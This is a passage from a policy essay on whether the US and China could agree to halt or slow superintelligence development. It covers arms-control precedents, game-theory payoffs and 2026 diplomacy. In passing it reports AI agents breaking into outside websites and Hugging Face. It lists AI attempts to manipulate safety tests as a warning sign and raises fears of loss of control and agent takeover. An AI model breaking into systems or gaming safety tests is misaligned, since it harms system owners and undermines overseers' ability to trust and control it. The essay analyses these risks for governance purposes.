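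Even a threat that nobody intends to carry out could start a war by mistake. Governments can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI, so two rivals might each believe they would win, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out. A state that expected its rival to become invulnerable soon would also have a reason to strike early. If a policy of threatened attacks had a 2% chance each year of causing a strike over a false alarm, the chance over 20 years would be

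1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%.

The 2% is only an illustration, but a halt might well need to last that long. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an uncontrolled race would carry a similar danger. A government choosing between a halt and a race would need to know which produces more false alarms, and nobody has good evidence on that.

It would be safer to be able to stop a nuclear power's AI project without attacking it. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States and China could install switches in each other's large data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips. Alternatively, new chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep running. Neither measure is in their draft, and both have problems. A government might use its switch during a quarrel over something else, hackers might find a way to trigger it, and a country could cheat by keeping some chips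 without switches. Both countries would also have to install the switches while they still trusted each other enough to do so.

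## What do earlier treaties on dangerous technology show?

Governments have tried to ban or limit atomic bombs, germ weapons, poison gas and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The results range from near-complete success to a ban that the Soviet Union secretly broke for almost two decades. Six cases are too few for statistics, and people mostly study the famous ones, but these cases suggest which parts of an AI agreement would be hard.

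| Agreement | What it restricts | How members check | Known cheating and the response | Why states agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Atomic weapons and dangerous nuclear work | Ownership and inspection by a UN authority | Never took effect | They didn't |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | New nuclear-armed states | International inspectors | Iraq, North Korea and others; tougher inspections, sanctions | Fear of nuclear war, access to nuclear energy |
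| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Germ weapons | No inspections | Soviet Union; no punishment | Doubts about military value |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Ozone-damaging chemicals | National reports, air measurements | Illegal production in China; a government crackdown | Measured damage, affordable substitutes |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Chemical weapons | Routine inspections, and short-notice ones that nobody has requested | Syria; air strikes, loss of voting rights | End of the Cold War, little need for the stockpiles |
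| New START, 2010 | American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | Satellites, mutual inspections | Russia openly suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 | Both sides had more than enough weapons |

### The offer of 1946

In June 1946, ten months after Hiroshima, the United States offered to put atomic energy under international control and eventually give up its bombs. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the offer grew out of a report by a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, with the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer leading its technical advisers. They thought inspections alone would not be enough, so they proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. The authority would also spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would have a head start if the arrangement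 collapsed.

Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan at the UN, made the terms harder for the Soviet Union. The Soviets would begin by letting others survey their nuclear resources, while the Americans kept their bombs until the last stage. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, objected that the Soviets could bargain only with what the Americans didn't know about their science and uranium, and that the United States wanted this information before deciding whether to continue. A few days after Baruch presented the plan, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All countries would destroy their bombs within three months, and each would punish its own violators. The Americans found that equally unacceptable.

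Inspection was just as difficult. Stalin didn't want foreigners looking around the Soviet Union, partly because they might find targets for an attack. Zaidi and Dafoe can't imagine any monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to the Soviets like a threat to their existence. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who regard this trade-off as an important obstacle to arms control in general.

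Baruch also wanted to remove the Security Council veto on atomic matters, so that no great power could shield itself from punishment. Wallace and other critics thought this hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with or without a vote. They were probably right, and the same applies to the vetoes that Scher and colleagues would give the United States and China over sanctions. A veto over inspections is more damaging, because it can stop other countries from discovering a violation.

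In December 1946 ten members of the UN commission voted for the American plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Their abstentions effectively ended the plan. By then the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Many American officials were also confident in their country's nuclear lead. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, thought the Soviets lacked both the industry and the uranium to catch up soon, but they tested a bomb in August 1949.

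Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better diplomacy wouldn't have saved the plan, because Stalin was determined to have a bomb and too many Americans wanted to keep theirs. They think it might have had a chance under very different conditions, such as rough equality between the two countries, which would have made it easier to find an even bargain. They also warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side.

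### Why states signed the others

States have found it easier to give up weapons they didn't much want. The United States renounced germ weapons in 1969, before there was a treaty, partly because officials doubted the weapons' military value and the country already had nuclear weapons. By the early 1990s, the United States and Russia had little use for their huge stocks of poison gas.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their nuclear weapons, while the other members promised never to build any in return for help with nuclear energy and a commitment to disarmament talks. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened governments into serious negotiations. According to Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-armed states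 volunteered to have their own commercial plants inspected too. The United States and China could make a similar offer if other countries feared that an AI treaty was a way to protect American and Chinese companies.

The Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals used in everyday products such as refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1985, scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following year DuPont, the largest maker of the chemicals responsible (CFCs), came out in favour of international limits, and it stood to profit from selling substitutes. The first version of the treaty only froze and then halved production of the main CFCs, and members tightened it later. Members also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries that had not joined, and paid for poorer countries to switch. Every country in the UN has now joined, and members have phased out about 99%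 of the chemicals covered.

The protocol also took effect only once it had at least eleven members that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption, so the first countries to join didn't have to restrain themselves while the largest users carried on. An AI treaty could set a similar threshold based on members' share of the world's AI chips, which would fill one of the gaps in Scher and colleagues' draft.

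American and Soviet leaders accepted the first limits on their long-range missiles in 1972, when each side could already destroy the other. The Soviets refused inspections for fear of spying, so both countries relied on satellites to check compliance. In 1987 both countries agreed to let inspectors in. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes how thirty Americans went to live beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, where for the next thirteen years they watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

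So a refusal to allow inspections need not be permanent. But states have mostly given up things they didn't want, could replace or already had enough of. Superintelligence looks more like the bomb in 1946, since one country is ahead of its rival and both suspect that the technology could be decisive. Encouragingly, Chinese developers are months behind the Americans, whereas the Soviets in 1946 were three years from their first bomb. The two sides are therefore closer to the equality that Zaidi and Dafoe thought might have helped then.

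### What inspectors caught and missed

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states declare their nuclear material and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) count it. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detecting when a state diverts enough for one bomb, which it estimates at 8 kilograms for plutonium. According to Baker, no state has ever tried to divert that much from a site under these inspections.

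Some states cheated by building secret sites. Iraq ran part of its nuclear weapons programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and other governments learned how far it had got only after defeating Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. The diplomats who designed the inspections had assumed that spies would find any secret sites, that most countries couldn't complete a weapons programme alone, and that governments would never let inspectors roam freely. After the discovery in Iraq, the International Atomic Energy Agency developed an additional agreement that lets inspectors visit a much wider range of places at short notice, but each state has to ratify it separately, and some still haven't.

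Baker finds that the strongest widely used verification system for each of three types of nuclear agreement has had no known major failure. This is good news, but there have been only a few known attempts to cheat against these systems. If there were three, a system that catches only 37% of cheats would still catch all of them about one time in twenty (0.37³ ≈ 0.05). The IAEA also depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to find secret sites, and an AI inspectorate probably would too.

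The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. A member could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviets greatly expanded their germ weapons programme, much of it inside an organisation that claimed to make medicines. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The Americans were suspicious but had no right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, admitted the violation in 1992.

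The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and its long secrecy is a reason to worry about relying on whistleblowers. If it averaged 20,000 staff over the 15 years before the first senior scientist defected, that was 300,000 person-years of work. A 1% chance per person per year of telling foreigners would have produced about 3,000 informants. Many of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and leaving the Soviet Union was extremely difficult, so whistleblowing should be more likely in an open society. But a secret AI project in a closed country might stay secret for years even if it were large.

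Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later spent more than six years negotiating inspections for it. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch countries that cheated and would expose government and commercial secrets.

Scientists can check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the atmosphere. In 2018 they reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising since about 2012, although countries had reported almost no production. Using measurements from South Korea and Japan, scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and by 2019 emissions had fallen sharply. Scientists needed no one's permission to sample the air, but a secret training run leaves no comparable trace there. The ozone layer could also tolerate a six-year delay in detection, but a forbidden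 training run could be over in months.

### After the cheating comes out

Soon after their first visits to North Korea in 1992, inspectors worked out that the country had produced more plutonium than it admitted. A 1994 deal with the United States probably slowed the weapons programme, but the deal collapsed. In January 2003 North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, claiming that it owed only one more day of the required three months' notice because it had begun to withdraw ten years earlier. It tested a bomb in October 2006. Other governments failed to prevent this, although they had 14 years after the first warning and almost four after the withdrawal. A country that left an AI treaty might need only a month to build what the treaty had banned.

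No country has ever used the Chemical Weapons Convention's unusually strong tool for exposing cheats, the "challenge inspection". Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory at short notice, and the executive council can block it only by a three-quarters majority. (In Scher and colleagues' draft, the council would have to approve such a visit unanimously.) A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal what its spies know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused looks innocent.

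Syria would have been an obvious candidate for a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Space War reports that Syria joined the convention in 2013, under American and Russian pressure, to avoid air strikes. By 2016 the weapons it had declared seemed to be gone. According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) later proved that Syria had broken the convention and used chemical weapons several times since 2014. After an attack on the town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead.

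Inspectors gained much better access in Syria after its ruler, Bashar al-Assad, lost power in 2024. OPCW (2026) reports that they have visited 20 locations since March 2025, and that Syria may have been required to declare at least two of them.

Russia had protected Assad throughout. Andersson Sundén and colleagues, who studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties, note that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power backs the violator. They suggest that under an AI treaty, unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to make the accusation. That would help against smaller countries, but the United States or China could still refuse to let the inspectors in. A trigger that produced many false alarms would also soon lose support.

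Limits can also end without secret cheating. New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits for the first time in more than half a century, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Vladimir Putin had offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too, but President Trump wanted a new treaty that included China.

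Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but made no arms-control commitments and set no timetable, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports. A week later, a Kremlin aide said that no separate three-way consultations on the subject were planned yet, Bashinform's *Ушаков* (2026) reports. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes that older arrangements for avoiding an accidental war continue. A halt on superintelligence might have to last for decades, longer than the 15 years that New START lasted.

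### Where AI is different

Baker is cautiously optimistic that governments could verify limits on AI. Most of the difficulties resemble ones that governments handled in nuclear arms control, and the supply of advanced chips is more concentrated than the supply of uranium. But this applies only to AI development that needs thousands of specialised chips, and it depends on engineers first developing affordable, secure ways to check those chips without exposing secrets.

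An AI treaty would require countries to give up more commercial value than most earlier treaties did. Sarin, a nerve gas, has no civilian use, whereas the same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. The ozone treaty shows that governments will restrict a profitable product, but refrigerator makers could switch to a substitute gas. With AI, the general ability that might prove dangerous is also much of what customers pay for. Aguirre proposes "Tool AI" as a substitute, and a treaty would be much easier to agree on if Tool AI turned out to be good enough.

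Private companies also do most of the work on advanced AI. In 1946 the US government owned its bomb programme and could offer to hand it over. To make a similar offer on AI, it would have to overrule some of the country's most valuable companies. Inspectors already visit private chemical and nuclear plants, so private ownership doesn't make inspection impossible. Hiring inspectors for AI would be harder. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

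The pace of AI is a more serious problem. Inspectors of chemical weapons still largely follow procedures from 1997, while AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months. Baker recommends starting with a limited inspection system and strengthening it when the chance arises, as governments did with nuclear energy. Nuclear inspections took more than thirty years to progress from checks on research reactors to the tougher system adopted after the discovery of Iraq's secret weapons program, but better algorithms could undermine a compute cap within a few years.

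An AI treaty would therefore need rules that members can change quickly. The Montreal Protocol is a useful precedent because a large enough majority can speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member. The IAEA could also adopt some improvements by majority vote, but those that each country had to ratify took years longer.

No event has yet shown the dangers of AI as Hiroshima showed those of nuclear weapons. Zaidi and Dafoe think this makes AI's dangers harder to grasp, especially since accident risks from AI can sound theoretical or fantastic. But Hiroshima didn't produce an agreement on nuclear weapons in 1946, and governments agreed to protect the ozone layer before its loss had caused a visible human disaster. A near miss might be enough to prompt an agreement, as the Cuban missile crisis and the discovery of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme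 were. Rival governments would have to interpret the evidence in roughly the same way, which is easier with a hole in the ozone layer than with a test of an AI model.

Additional nuclear weapons also add little security once a country can retaliate after any attack, so both sides could accept a ceiling of 1,550 warheads. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop being an advantage.

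The comparison with nuclear weapons assumes that the owner of a superintelligence would stay in control of it. In 1946 the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted the bomb because a bomb does what its owner intends, whereas no country had anything to gain from a damaged ozone layer. If leaders came to believe that nobody could control superintelligence, they would give up little of military value by agreeing not to build it, and the Montreal Protocol would be the better precedent. If they believe that whoever builds it first will control it, their position is closer to Truman's and Stalin's.

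## Would the United States and China agree?

Whether a government gains by holding back on superintelligence depends on how dangerous it thinks racing would be and on what its rival does. A simple game with invented numbers shows how these two factors interact.

Two countries each choose to race or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 4. But whether one country races or both do, there is the same chance, p, of a disaster that leaves each with −100 instead.

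| Average payoff to a country | Formula | p = 1% | p = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| It races alone | 10 − 110p | 8.9 | −1 |
| Both race | 4 − 104p | 2.96 | −6.4 |
| It holds back while the other races | −100p | −1 | −10 |

At 1%, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. It gets 8.9 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 2.96 instead of −1 if the rival races. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both countries race and get 2.96 each, although each would get 6 if both held back.

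At 10%, racing alone is worth less than joint restraint, so a country that trusts its rival to hold back will hold back too. It will still race if it expects the rival to, because the danger then exists anyway and racing at least keeps it from being left behind. This is an assurance game, also called a trust dilemma, and it has two stable outcomes: both countries hold back, or both race. The prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game where racing alone is worth exactly as much as joint restraint:

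10 − 110p = 6, so p = 4/110 ≈ 3.6%.

Beyond that point, the more dangerous the race, the less trust a country needs. It should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than

(4 − 4p) ÷ 106p,

which is 72% when p is 5%, 34% when p is 10%, and 15% when p is 20%.

These results depend heavily on the prize for racing alone. If it were worth 50 instead of 10, the switch would come at about 29%, so a government that expects superintelligence to bring world dominance would have to see a much higher risk before restraint made sense. The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts it at 1% and the other at 10%, the first races whatever the other does, and the second, knowing this, races too. An agreement therefore depends on persuading the government that sees less danger.

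The game also assumes that a second racer adds no danger, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, a closer race is riskier. If the second racer raised the chance of disaster from 10% to more than about 13.5%, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is an assurance game. Their title alludes to a 2024 recommendation that the US pursue AGI through a programme like the wartime Manhattan Project, made by a commission that advises Congress on China. They accept the beliefs that motivate such a programme and try to show that the same beliefs make racing a terrible idea.

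Supporters of racing believe that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and put their own survival first. The advantage would be decisive only if superintelligence increased the country's power suddenly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

But a rival that saw such a leap coming would have good reason to attack before the project was finished. A country could race without much risk of war only if its rival didn't realise what was at stake, couldn't find out about the project, or expected to win. A rival that didn't realise what was at stake wouldn't be racing, so there would be no one to beat. Katzke and Futerman think it is unrealistic to keep such a large project secret. And a rival that expected to win would have to be so close behind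 that neither country had time to be careful.

A sudden leap also leaves the least time to learn how to control the system, and a system that could defeat every army would endanger its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower the rest of their own country, so an American project meant to protect democracy from China might end democracy in the United States.

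If leaders accept all this, each country prefers joint restraint to winning the race, and the remaining problem is whether each trusts the other to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, a country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will too. They conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still be enough.

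That seems too optimistic. They rate being left behind as only slightly worse than a race between both countries, yet elsewhere they treat being at a rival's mercy as the worst thing that can happen to a state. If being left behind is worth −100 in the game above, a country that sees a 10% risk of disaster has to be 93% sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same.

Similarly, in one of their own examples, an American government on the verge of superintelligence sees a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build it if America doesn't. If the government cares only about national survival, it goes ahead. An agreement would change that decision only if it reduced the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10%, so inspectors would have to be good, though they could miss some things.

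Katzke and Futerman also expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from ordinary commercial AI, which would let inspectors check it without learning much else. That is harder to believe now that the strongest models are commercial products and companies use them to develop the next ones.

The larger difficulty is that leaders may believe in the prize but not the danger. In November 2026 Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. A president who believes that and puts the risk of disaster at 1% is in a prisoner's dilemma with a very large prize. Katzke and Futerman's argument might change such a president's mind, but they haven't shown that anyone in office has accepted it.

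### Is China racing to superintelligence?

Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States and China are racing to build superintelligence. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that China doesn't obviously talk or behave, at least in public, as if it were trying to get there first. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. Much of the lobbying for policies that a race would justify comes from technology companies, which have a commercial interest in those policies. The US government hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing either, since it has let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

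This is useful evidence against the claim that China will certainly build superintelligence if America doesn't, but weaker evidence about what China's leaders intend, because a secret programme might look much the same in public as no programme. Rendall and colleagues also cite an NBC report from October 2025 that people in China had begun to talk about superintelligence. China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology, as War on the Rocks (2026) notes, though a government could want that without wanting superintelligence. Since Chinese developers are only months behind, China could join a race quickly if its leaders decided that one had begun. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could lead China to do so.

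Some Americans would rather get far ahead first and negotiate afterwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that if the United States had a healthy lead, it could use some of it to work on safety and then oversee an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China won't attack before America succeeds, and that a future US government will care enough about safety to use the lead for it. They say it also assumes that China will accept American terms, or that America can overthrow the Chinese government without intolerable losses. The United States had a commanding nuclear lead when it presented the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union responded by building its own bomb.

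### Three meetings in 2026

American and Chinese officials had last held formal talks on AI in May 2024, under President Biden. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between the two governments. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone so long without official talks on the technology.

The US National Security Council and State Department led the American side in the earlier talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. After the May summit, trade negotiators took over most of the work on both sides, as Fudan University notes, citing Reuters. These negotiators already meet often, which makes the AI talks easier to sustain, but a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt the talks.

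Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Chinese and US teams discussed AI in September during trade consultations. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that their published versions of the announcement are almost identical, except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence".

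But Trump told reporters that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He thought America was ahead by at least a year and didn't want to open up its AI work to China. China's account of the meeting emphasised that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries should prevent its misuse. The account echoed their 2024 agreement that humans must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

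On 10 November, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to work together against security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit there, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle AI, VOA reports.

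The next day Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions that AI makes and not to let it carry out major military actions autonomously. VOA notes that the agreement doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor it. The two governments would also have to decide which military actions count as major.

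After the summit, Trump sounded more open to rules. Frudd quotes him promising "joint guardrails" and saying that both countries wanted moderate safety regulations, but not ones that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". In the same round of interviews, Bessent said America must stay ahead.

These positions are reasonably compatible. A rule about accidents or nuclear weapons takes almost nothing from the leader, while a limit on training would reduce its lead. The Chinese statements from September and November likewise concern risks and human control, and don't offer to slow development. The Center for American Progress argued before the September meeting that safety work needed time most, but nothing the two governments agreed on will provide any. They have accepted no limit on training, chips or research, and none of their agreements includes enforcement or verification.

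Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, thinks Trump is more willing to talk because he is confident in the American lead, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. A country that is confident in its lead can feel safe talking but see no need to give anything up. Many Chinese commentators are suspicious of the American request for talks. According to Asia Times (2026), some attributed it to fear that China was gaining the upper hand, and expected Washington to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway.

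Trump and Xi should meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What a hotline can do

War on the Rocks calls the dialogue and the incident channel confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and help them communicate in a crisis. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the Americans used it to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. A later communication system grew out of the hotline, and the United States and Russia extended that system to cyber incidents in 2013. President Obama used it in October 2016 to warn Vladimir Putin about interference in the American election.

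An AI channel could be useful in a similar way. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked into outside websites, including an Australian government data portal. If an American company's agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. A phone call wouldn't prove that there was no attack, but it would be better than silence. War on the Rocks also mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly started a war between the two countries during the American campaign against Iran in the spring.

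Much depends on details that the governments haven't published. The Straits Times quotes an investor, Stephen Wu, asking whether a stolen model or a market crash would count as an "incident", and who would answer the call at each end. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the two leaders produces only "a channel rather than a process" unless each country has agencies that can test models, set thresholds and act on the results.

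None of this changes the payoffs in the game, and a hotline can't show that a country has stopped training. But talks might change what each government believes. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, both governments might raise their estimates of the danger, perhaps from 1% to 10%, which would greatly change their incentives. The tests could also be reassuring, which would weaken the case for a halt.

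Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that both countries would gain by sharing safety tests and safeguards. China has something to contribute because it already makes companies register and test their models. Its researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety also rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026, according to figures from the research group Concordia AI in Jewish World Review. Rendall and colleagues point to a Cold War precedent, in which the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons because it didn't want its rival to lose control of its weapons. But safety research is harder to share when it also makes models more useful.

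Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* would postpone red lines and limits on releasing models until gradual confidence-building has restored a minimum of trust. That is probably the most realistic order, but it could take years, and limits on training become harder to check as algorithms improve. Confidence-building also tends to become an end in itself, as War on the Rocks warns, and a government can abandon it at any time. In 2023, after invading Ukraine, Russia stopped sharing information about its armed forces under a European confidence-building agreement.

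### Voters, Congress and the United Nations

Pressure at home could make an American president want more than a hotline. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute poll, 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. That is good evidence that people would like everyone to hold back, but we can't tell from it how many would still want American companies to wait if China's carried on, or whether they would accept Chinese inspectors in American data centres as part of an agreement. A more informative poll would have people choose between a race and a verified halt, with the drawbacks of each explained.

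Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. Some of them want to go much further than Trump on AI. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and thinks this can't wait until 2027, VOA reports. Her demand isn't the party's policy, however. In June, Democratic Senator Mark Kelly introduced two less sweeping bills to preserve human judgement and accountability in the armed forces' use of AI, but according to Frudd neither has passed.

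The new Congress can hold hearings and pass bills regulating American companies, though Trump could veto them. But only the president can negotiate and ratify a treaty with China. An American law might still help diplomacy, because binding limits on American companies would be evidence for Beijing that the United States was willing to hold back. Cooperation in an assurance game requires that kind of evidence, but in a prisoner's dilemma China would take advantage of the limits.

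Also in November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a global framework on AI within a year. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to keep governments to that timetable. The Secretary-General can bring countries together but can't impose rules on them. The main attraction of negotiating through the UN is that other countries would have a say, whereas MIRI's draft would give most of the power to Washington and Beijing. But it is unclear why Trump would accept from the UN what he has rejected everywhere else.

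### Could a pact work without trust?

Shlomit Wagman, who used to run Israel's authority against money laundering and terrorist financing, thinks the United States and China could agree. *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that the two countries need to agree only on a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of AI that can copy itself or improve its successors. They needn't agree about censorship, surveillance or the values AI should serve.

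Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs, rather than on a permanent limit on the speed of AI development. If those signs showed that a dangerous ability was arriving faster than the safeguards against it, specified kinds of development would slow or pause. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research by itself, increasingly clever attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual jump in compute use. Wagman concedes that perfect verification is impossible, so the aim is to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that each side is better off complying.

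The game gives an idea of how detectable that is. Take the prisoner's dilemma, with a 1% chance of disaster, and suppose the only punishment for cheating is that the rival starts racing too. A cheat who escapes detection gets 8.9, and one who is caught early gets 2.96. If the chance of being caught is d, cheating on average pays less than the 6 from joint restraint when

8.9 − 5.94d < 6, or d > 49%.

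So a roughly even chance of catching a cheat could sustain a pact between countries that would otherwise race, without an outside body to punish violations. This strongly supports Wagman's argument. But if racing alone were worth 50, the necessary chance of detection would rise to 93%. The rival also has to detect the cheating early enough to catch up. The threat of an American response might not deter China if it expected that response anyway, and the United States might think that a country a year behind couldn't respond in time.

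The warning signs are the weaker part of the plan, because a government that was ahead would have a strong reason to deny that one had appeared. METR couldn't tell whether Anthropic had crossed such a line even from inside the company, and American and Chinese officials would have to reach a firmer conclusion about each other's labs with less access. Of the signs Wagman lists, a jump in compute is the easiest to confirm from outside.

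## Could voluntary slowing replace a binding agreement?

Companies could slow down without waiting for a treaty, which can take years, and since the summer of 2026 several have said they want to. A company can make a pledge quickly, but it can drop the pledge just as quickly, and its rivals have no duty to follow.

In June 2026 Anthropic called for a coordinated, verifiable way to slow or briefly stop frontier development. The Irish Times (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks a pause by one company would be the easiest kind to arrange but would mainly change who was in the lead. A pause that achieved more would require several well-funded laboratories to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it.

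In "Pacing the Frontier", their July statement, laboratory staff asked for the tools to slow down but left open whether to use them. A copy of the signatory list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, shows 1,134 signatories on 28 July, 267 of them anonymous. Laboratory leaders also supported it. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI helped shape the wording. Nolan quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many signatories and said they didn't want a pause.

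By September Amodei did want to slow down, and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up AI research, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He also thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't have learned much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of that time. They can learn much from today's models, so he thinks an extra year or two might greatly reduce the danger.

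The essay proposes three steps. Companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately.

In November Amodei proposed turning much of this into law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and the government could block dangerous ones. The law would also require embedded evaluators, limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones, and hold back models above certain capability levels until safety had improved to match. He still rejects a full pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

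### Checking a pledge from inside

A pledge might need an embedded evaluator, an outsider with roughly the access of an employee. One of Anthropic's new rules shows why, because it restricts internal use of a model. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on making later models more capable, although safety research may go ahead.

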